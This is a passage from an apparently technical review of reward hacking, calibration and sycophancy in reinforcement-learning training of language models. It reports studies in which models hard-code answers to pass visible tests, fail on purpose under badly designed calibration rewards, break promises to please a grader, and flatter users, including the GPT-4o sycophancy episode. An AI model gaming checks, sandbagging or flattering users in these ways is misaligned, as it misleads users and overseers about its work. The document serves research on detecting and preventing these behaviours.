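*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) examined how a hack's initial frequency affects its spread. Prime Intellect, which builds tools for AI training, asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the use of one word. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 answers per step. The last column below gives the simple model's prediction if log-odds grow by 0.23 per step, a rate that fits the results for "midnight".

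| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps to 50% | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 |

The model's prediction for "forgotten" was accurate, but the rarer words took much longer to spread than predicted. At first, "Tuesday" appeared only about once every five steps, so the reward rarely had anything to reinforce. By step 100 it appeared in 47.7 per cent of stories and was still spreading.

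Prime Intellect's data don't extend far enough to support its conclusion that no level of rarity makes a hack safe. At 128 answers per step, a hack that occurs in one in a million answers would take about 7,800 steps on average to appear once.

The difficulty of the honest task also mattered. In another set of runs, the prompt listed writing rules and the hidden reward was for the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the honest reward, which it almost never managed, the hidden reward reached 50 per cent after 38 steps. With seven rules and partial credit, it took 77 steps. The company attributes this to the competing learning signal from a task the model can still improve on. If the task is impossible or already mastered, the hack is the main way left to earn more reward.

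### Predicting the takeover with SimHack

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) cite Prime Intellect's result in *SimHack* but found that a hack's starting frequency alone does not determine when it takes over. They collected 325 runs on programming problems using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. One environment let the model write its own test function, and the other showed example tests that the model could pass with hard-coded answers. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the sampled answers were hacks. Some policies that hacked more often before training reached onset later than policies that had hacked less.

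SimHack is a simulator that tracks three probabilities for each problem: a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step, it samples answers and updates the probabilities for all problems, since learning to hack one can make hacks more likely on others. The developers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin in the larger model under eight training recipes not used in the fitting.

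SimHack's median prediction for each recipe differed from the observed median by 11.3 per cent on average. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5 per cent. One of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero under both methods. Its runs probably never reached onset, since the developers recorded such runs as ending at the last step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error would be 12.9 per cent, which is still good.

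Hacking also began earlier when more answers were sampled per problem or easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that putting easy problems first concentrates the hard ones late in training, which leaves few correct answers to compete with the hack. In real training, four problem orderings they selected with SimHack delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four standard orderings.

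In the environment with visible tests, ordinary wrong programs that passed only those tests were common at first and clearly hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated. This is probably because hard-coding works on almost any problem with visible tests, while a program with an ordinary bug passes only when the tests happen to miss the bug.

Hacks became dominant in these runs even though most of the runs used a KL penalty, with β at 0.001. That β is too small for the runs to show how well the ordinary penalty would work at CARE-RFT's β of 0.04.

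### False passes that did not spread

Zhang's main experiment provides the best evidence that persistent errors do not always grow. One group of runs trained small coding models on 250 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A second group used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both groups used GRPO for 400 steps with no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain the results.

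The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the share of false passes stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. Doubling the length of training did not make it grow either. For the main model, accuracy on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower after training on the weak tests, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on that difference. An audit found real bugs in about 48 per cent of the false passes, so they were not all caused by overly strict new tests.

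The results probably differ from SimHack's because the wrong programs that passed didn't share a shortcut that training could reinforce. In the largest category of false passes, all 55 programs were different from one another. They looked like genuine attempts with mistakes, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. They also received no more reward than correct programs, whereas a hack that works on nearly every hard problem will often score higher than genuine attempts.

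EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difficulty. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to get models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to transfer hacking from one problem to another. SimHack's runs also used Qwen3 models, but all the problems in an environment shared one loophole, which may have made transfer much easier.

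### From one hack to pursuing reward in general

Reward training can also reinforce a more general strategy than any particular hack. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models learn to do whatever they believe the grader rewards. OpenAI collaborated on the study with Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

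The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The difference between the copies showed how strongly beliefs about the grader affected behaviour.

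They applied this method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training the model to hack increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

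The o3 results come from coding tasks and may not apply elsewhere. The invented documents may also have made honesty more prominent generally, since the early checkpoint broke fewer promises under both conditions than it had before it was given them. Still, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

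When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues reward gives the same answers, with the same confidence, as one that follows the developers' intentions. Both receive the same reward, so a penalty that relaxes on confident, rewarded behaviour relaxes equally for both.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as evidence that training on overt hacks can increase misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Deng and colleagues cite the same study among those showing that training can find hacks that are rare at first and rapidly amplify them. They also cite an August 2026 report by Anthropic that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than its staff could filter or fix them.

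### Are hacked outputs confident, and how far have they moved?

None of these studies reports the entropy of hacked outputs or their probability ratio to the reference model. The closest measurement comes from Prime Intellect, where differences in the hidden reward within each group grew as the rewarded word spread, peaked when about half the answers contained it, and then fell to almost zero. By then nearly all the sampled answers contained the word, but the measurement doesn't cover how confidently the policy chose the rest of the text.

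The "copper" hack rose from 0.31 to 50 per cent of stories, a factor of about 160. In the digit-replacement task, hacks rose from 39.1 to 97.2 per cent, a factor of only 2.5. These figures describe whole classes of answers, so r for particular tokens may be quite different. They suggest that a hack can be dominant without a high r if the starting model already used it often. Capping the penalty would change little for such a hack, as in the earlier coding example.

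Entropy could also vary within a hacked answer. A model might be almost certain to write a fake test function but vary the code around it, and averaging over all tokens would hide that certainty. Deng and colleagues plan to release their data, which cover more than 19.3 million sampled answers and include hack labels. The starting models are public, so other researchers could use the text to calculate how likely each hack was under the reference. Measuring r and entropy during training would also require the trained policies' token probabilities or saved weights.

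## Whether confidence still tracks correctness after reward training

Loosening a training constraint where a model is confident makes sense only to the extent that confidence indicates quality. Before reward training, there is some reason to think it does, because a language model learns its probabilities by predicting text, and it predicts best when those probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Reward training raises the probability of any answer that scored above its group's average, so the model's confidence gradually comes to reflect past reward.

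### How reward gets into the probabilities

Under the ordinary penalty, the best policy's confidence is the reference model's confidence adjusted by the reward, so any confidence that training adds comes from the grader.

Even a perfectly accurate grader can produce overconfidence this way. On some questions, a model can narrow the answer down to two candidates but can't tell which is right. If the more plausible one is right 60 per cent of the time, a model that gives the candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 is perfectly calibrated and answers 52 per cent of these questions correctly. A model that always picks the more plausible candidate gets 60 per cent right. Reward training favours the second model, whose samples all agree even though it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. With β at 0.04, the best policy under the ordinary penalty picks the more plausible candidate 99.6 per cent of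 the time. Even with β at 0.5, it does so 69 per cent of the time.

### Evidence that calibration gets worse

The clearest controlled evidence is about refusals. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a necessary number removed. Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards, and two of the other models stopped refusing altogether on that set.

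The reward explains the fall. Every training problem had an answer, and a refusal earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore had a higher expected reward than a refusal.

Replacing 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding only refusals on them, mostly reversed the damage. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1 to 73 per cent on unanswerable mathematics and from 1 to 94 per cent on SelfAware's unanswerable factual questions, although the added problems were all mathematical. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell by 0 to 10 points, depending on the model and benchmark. The smallest model hardly improved until at least 30 per cent of its training problems were unanswerable. Refusal rates measure confidence only indirectly, since a model could be unsure and still guess because guessing had earned reward.

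In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured calibration directly by testing released models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. As in the CARE-RFT tests, they measured confidence by agreement among ten answers. The table compares the ECE of four reasoning models with that of the models they were built from or are closely related to. Supervised training here means training a model to imitate written reasoning, which often comes from a stronger model.

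| Reasoning model | How developers trained it | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero | Reward training only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Supervised training only | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Supervised training only | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Supervised, then reward training | 0.146 | 0.120 |

Calibration was worse after reward training alone, but it worsened most in a model trained only to imitate reasoning. Reward training is therefore not the only cause. The developers of these models used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one training stage. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that combining supervised and reward training is disputed, because a study by Li and Ng found that reward training often increases hallucination even after supervised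 training.

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both ordinary instruction-tuned models and models rewarded only for accuracy were severely overconfident when they stated their confidence as a number. Before reward training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got only 13.8 per cent of mathematics questions right, and its expected calibration error was 0.77. In this case, the overconfidence existed before reward training, which failed to correct it.

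### Evidence that it improves

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about stated confidence. It compared reward-trained models such as DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-32B with counterparts that had only supervised training. The reward-trained models had a lower ECE and were better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Their calibration advantage held on every reasoning benchmark tested. Like GLM-4-Z1-32B, these models had supervised training first, which may be why they did better than DeepMath-Zero.

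A model can also rank its answers well without being calibrated. If it states 0.99 confidence for its right answers and 0.95 for its wrong ones, it ranks them perfectly but is far too confident when it is wrong. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, found this combination in models they had trained on mathematics, where confidence rose overall and the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers became clearer.

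A rule that loosens a restraint above some level of confidence depends mainly on whether confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so this result supports such rules. But Zhao and colleagues measured the ranking on problems much like the training ones, with an accurate answer key. For the ranking to help with reward hacking, the model would have to be less confident in its hacks than in its correct answers, and a grader that mistakenly rewards hacks would shrink that difference.

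### Confidence as the reward

Some methods go further than loosening a restraint and reward confidence itself. Intuitor, the method that Zhao and colleagues introduced, replaces GRPO's answer key with *self-certainty*, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from an even spread over the vocabulary:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(even spread ‖ policy)

With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split of probability scores 0, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.51, and a split of 0.99 and 0.01 scores 1.61. The score has no upper limit, so a more certain policy always receives a higher reward. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems with this reward and, in a separate run, with a reward based on the answer key. Neither run trained on programming, which LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval test.

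| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO with answer key | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.673 | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| MATH500 | 0.544 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.153 |
| CRUXEval | 0.236 | 0.341 | 0.416 |

These are large gains for a method that doesn't use correct answers, and they show that the starting model's confidence contained useful information. The gains also came early: after only ten updates, Intuitor scored 0.811 on GSM8K, which was higher than both GRPO's 0.758 at that point and Intuitor's final score.

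Majority voting bases the reward on agreement instead of token probabilities. The model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way with 32 answers per question. On two of three training sets, the model matched the best results of training with an answer key. On the third and hardest, the DAPO problems, accuracy rose until somewhere between 400 and 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped.

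By then, the model was writing an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained by majority vote on science questions. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned full reward because all the samples agreed.

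Shafayat and colleagues explain that the reward measures only consistency, so a policy can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. The policy learns to do this when it is easier than learning the actual task, which would account for the earlier collapse on harder problems.

The collapse also shows that measures of confidence can diverge widely. The answers agreed almost completely, while the tokens before the final answer were close to random. A restraint that relaxed when answers agreed would have relaxed fully, but one that relaxed when average entropy was low might not have relaxed at all. The average KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply just as accuracy fell, so drift was a clear warning sign. The ordinary penalty grows with that drift, but at the β of 0.001 in these runs it was too weak to stop the collapse. A capped penalty would hardly have reacted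 to the tokens whose probability was rising.

### Why the gains come first

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains the early gains and the later collapse mathematically. If each round of training reached its optimum under the KL penalty, a majority-vote reward would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) per round. With β at 0.5, an answer that starts with 40 per cent of the samples would have 83 per cent after one round and 97 per cent after two. As long as the majority answer stays the same, the policy converges on it completely, whether it is right or wrong. Training therefore *sharpens* the model's initial preferences, which raises accuracy where the most common answer was already right.

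In one test, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for high-probability answers. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training made the model more certain of the answer it started with.

In longer runs on thousands of problems, He and colleagues compared five confidence rewards, and all five eventually failed. Self-certainty and majority voting failed gradually. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because that probability shrinks with each added token. At 0.99 per token, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.90 and a hundred have 0.37. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that a model trained with an entropy reward repeated a few tokens until it reached the length limit.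 He and colleagues tuned the KL penalty and three other settings, which changed when the collapse came. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Training on wrong answers doesn't always reinforce errors. When they trained the model on single problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation that applies to large batches. All questions share the same weights, and in a typical batch a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong majority votes therefore do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions.

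To test this, they calculated how closely the update from a faulty reward would align with the update from the answer key. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means the faulty reward's update points away from the answer key's. In one comparison they reversed a share of the correct labels at random, and in the other they reversed about the same share by a rule that marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right.

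| Share of labels reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values just above 1 are due to estimation error.) On the same model, majority voting scored 1.00, although 7.5 per cent of its labels were wrong. Intuitor's self-certainty scored 0.90 because it favours one kind of answer on every question. This is strong evidence that errors cancel out when they are scattered but not when they are shared, as the research on faulty checkers also found. The result is encouraging for confidence-based designs as long as a model's confident mistakes are unrelated, but a reward hack that works across many questions produces related ones.

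Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, well short of the point where others saw collapse. Training with the answer key still gave better results than training by majority vote. On MATH-500, the most common of 64 answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time before training, 77.2 per cent after training by majority vote and 84.5 per cent after training with the answer key.

### Where confidence should come from

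Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to freeze the reward signal so that the policy can't change it during training. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority votes from the starting model once and trained on those fixed labels, which kept training stable and performed about as well as live voting. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when they used self-certainty as the reward. When a frozen copy of the starting model did the scoring, the policy learned by about step 100 to append an extra problem that it had already solved, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current policy avoided this.

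The two results are compatible because a stored label fixes the answer to each question before the policy writes anything, while a frozen scorer has to rate each new text the policy produces. The policy can therefore learn to produce text that the scorer overrates.

Another of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies supports a limited use of confidence. They kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the starting model's answers agreed most, a selection that requires no answer key. Training on these by majority vote stayed stable for three passes through the data and nearly matched ordinary training on the full set. Confidence was a useful guide here because they measured it before reward training had changed it. CARE-RFT's r and the agreement among current samples lack this advantage because both change during training.

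### Weighting a correct answer by confidence

*CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still checks answers against an answer key but scales the reward by the model's confidence. A right answer earns a reward of s and a wrong one −s, where s is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reason that a hesitant right answer may be a lucky guess, while a confident wrong one reveals a serious misunderstanding. The gains over GRPO were small on most tests. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 63.1 to 64.3 per cent on MATH and from 78.4 to 79.2 per cent on GSM8K.

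Without a further limit, the method collapsed within a few steps, and the model produced only wrong answers with very low confidence. This happened because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If four answers are all wrong and have confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the last has the smallest penalty, so it gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a right answer gets when two in eight are right. On hard problems, training therefore reinforced wrong answers that had low confidence.

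The fix was to count any confidence below 0.8 as 0.8. The least confident answer in this group would still get 1.73, because GRPO rescales the smaller gap, but the model would gain nothing by lowering its confidence further. The repaired method still gives its largest rewards to confident answers that match the answer key, which would include confident hacks if the key were faulty.

### Rewarding calibration itself

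A more direct approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for stating it accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues start with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract a Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. If c is the stated confidence, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, where it is p². Because p² rises with p, this rewards the model both for reporting its confidence accurately and for being right more often.

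Small changes to this formula can reward deliberately wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). A model can always give an answer it knows to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated and earns 0 under all three rewards below. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt when the model states its true chance of success.

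| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

When the reward is the Brier score alone, failing on purpose scores better than any honest attempt that isn't certain to succeed. When the Brier score counts double, failing on purpose scores better than any honest attempt with less than an even chance of success. Only the reward in the middle column always favours trying. Tan and colleagues prove which pairs of reward functions are safe in this sense, and in their experiments, models failed selectively under unsafe rewards but not under safe ones.

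CoCA, the method in *Confidence Before Answering*, avoids the conflict by separating the two goals. The model states its confidence before it answers. CoCA rewards the confidence tokens for matching the share of right answers in the group, and the answer tokens only for correctness. After the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics alone, its ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions.

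Calibration training can therefore repair much of the damage when the grader is accurate. It can't protect against the grader's mistakes, because "right" in all these formulas means "accepted by the grader". If a hack passes a test suite every time, the model earns the highest reward by stating a confidence of 1, and its measured calibration is then perfect. These methods also train the model's stated confidence, not the token probabilities that CARE-RFT and similar designs use.

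### Confident pursuit of the wrong goal

Confidence can also mislead when the grader has made no mistakes. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple platform video game. During training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

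The CoinRun agent was a small game-playing network, but Shi and colleagues' refusal experiment shows the same problem in language models. Every training problem had an answer, so always giving a number earned as much reward as giving one only when the problem determined it. The models then kept giving numbers on unanswerable problems. In one example, the task was to find the number erased from a list, but the problem omitted the fact that the list starts at 1. The trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers, worked through the algebra and answered 37. Adding unanswerable problems to the training data had the same effect as moving the coin in CoinRun.

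A simpler explanation is that training suppressed the phrase "I don't know", which never earned reward. That makes it harder to explain why, in Højmark and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's o3, later checkpoints sided more with whatever they believed the grader wanted. This pattern suggests a broad aim rather than one suppressed phrase.

Training measurements can't reveal this kind of error, just as they can't distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that follows its developers' intentions. As long as the coin is at the end of the level, an agent that goes for the coin and one that goes for the end make the same moves with the same confidence and earn the same reward. More training levels of the same kind, or a held-out test set drawn from them, would raise confidence in both agents. To tell them apart, someone has to guess which correlation might break and build a test that breaks it.

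Allowing more drift from the reference model could make the problem worse, but there is little evidence. Training calculates the KL penalty only on answers to training questions, so it affects behaviour in unfamiliar situations only indirectly, through the shared weights. In the CARE-RFT runs, capping the penalty did not make the model less likely to admit ignorance, but the reference model already behaved this way, and the skewed penalty still supports such behaviour. It would do little to stop a new goal that was rare in the reference model.

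The total amount a model changes during training seems to be a poor predictor of harm. Yao and colleagues compared the weights of several reasoning models with those of their base models. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights had changed nearly 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, yet its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose by 2.7 points. DeepMath-Zero's accuracy fell by 20.1 points, a loss of more than a third, even though its weights had changed little. However, distance between weights is not the same as KL divergence, and the two models differ in many other ways.

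## Sycophancy as a confident and regularly rewarded error

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear even when the facts or good judgment call for a correction. Agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only *inappropriate agreement*, where the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have challenged or qualified. A model that habitually agrees gets much of its reward for agreeing with users who are right, and the habit carries over to users who are wrong.

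Some of the best-known early measurements of sycophancy come from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers questioned the assistants' answers and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers even when they had stated high confidence in them.

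### From raters to reward model to policy

The bias can begin with the people who compare answers. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset for 23 features, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, which counteracts the bias when the user is mistaken.

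A reward model turns these choices into scores. In the standard version, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 53 per cent of the time, the agreeing answer scores log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when raters' choices fit this model, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds favour it. Agreement can therefore score lower on average even if raters prefer it in most comparisons, provided they prefer it only slightly in those and strongly prefer the correction in the rest.

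Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the sycophantic answers from thousands of samples for their high scores.

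Reward training then changes how often the policy agrees. Under the ordinary reverse KL penalty with weight β, Shapira and colleagues' result for the best policy can be written as:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(reward/β) over agreeing answers) / (the same average over corrections)

Both averages are over the reference model's answers. Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement, using prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three open reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers from another model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on the prompts where agreement had scored higher,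 and fell on the rest. Part of the gap in scores may reflect tone, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the two sets of answers.

A weaker penalty doesn't always increase sycophancy, even when agreement has the higher average score. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 per cent of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1 per cent score 5. If the reference model agrees 30 per cent of the time, the best policy agrees 39 per cent of the time at a β of 2, but only 1.4 per cent at a β of 0.5, because the weaker penalty lets it put most of its probability on the few corrections that score 5.

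### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

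The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

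Before OpenAI released the update, offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive results. It later added such tests and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

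Here, users' approval was part of both the reward and the evidence used to check the result, so the check could not expose the error in the reward. Neither OpenAI account mentions a KL penalty, and both attribute the problem to the feedback and how the company weighted it.

### How common sycophancy is now, and when it appears

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, so current training does not make sycophancy inevitable. Placing a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini.

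The same researchers found that human preference data favour agreement less uniformly than the usual explanation suggests. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, users responding to messages with an invalid moral or interpersonal claim preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected across five countries, people preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points.

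AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time when the instructions emphasized the value and 36.9 per cent when they emphasized its opposite. This small gap had grown throughout training.

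How much a KL penalty can limit sycophancy depends on how often the reference model already agrees with users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. The reference model in reward training is usually the one produced by supervised training, so the middle column below matters most. The figures are percentage ranges across the three families.

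| Test | After pretraining | After supervised training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 59–78 | 51–61 | 43–68 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71–72 | 80–92 | 92–94 |
| Validates or spares the user when giving advice | 41–53 | 75–84 | 74–87 |

The final rate was at most 1.2 times the rate after supervised training in all nine comparisons. The largest rise was on the opinion test for OLMo 3, and most of it came during the last stage, which used verifiable rewards. Preference training may still have contributed indirectly, because models trained that way wrote much of the supervised training data.

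Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger rise in the same OLMo 3 model. They asked multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged it with replies such as "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after supervised training and 32 per cent after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The rate then stayed stable through training on verifiable rewards.

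The two papers' results probably differ because they apply different pressure. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, so even after supervised training the model often gave in. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models rarely gave up a correct answer before post-training when challenged without an argument. Some kinds of sycophancy are therefore much rarer in the starting model than others.

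### What sycophantic training does to calibration

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding agreement damages a model's calibration. Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording. After 750 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, its expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the result does not support the "collapse" in the title.

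Sahoo's result does not show that sycophancy is harmless to calibration either. Sahoo measured calibration on standard test questions, not on prompts in which a user states a mistaken opinion. The training may also have been too weak, since the starting model tended to resist the planted answers.

### A threefold rise

Suppose one token determines whether a model agrees with a user's mistake, and training raises the probability of agreeing from 30 to 90 per cent. The ratio of the token's new probability to its reference probability, r, is then 3. It cannot exceed 3.33, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

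With β at 0.04, the ordinary reverse KL penalty pulls the agreeing token down with a force of 0.04 × log 3, or 0.044. CARE-RFT's skewed penalty, with α at 0.8, pulls it down with a force of 0.0008. Both penalties also push the displaced correction back up, which brings the total pull towards the reference to 0.12 under the ordinary penalty and 0.015 under the skewed one. CARE-RFT again removes most of the restraint, but the ordinary penalty provided little. Under the ordinary penalty, a hack that began at one in a million needs a reward gap of 0.55 to reach even odds, while agreement that began at 30 per cent needs a gap of only 0.034.

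The next table shows where training would settle if it reached its optimum and used the reward model's scores without rescaling. The reference model agrees 30 per cent of the time, and the first column shows how often raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction.

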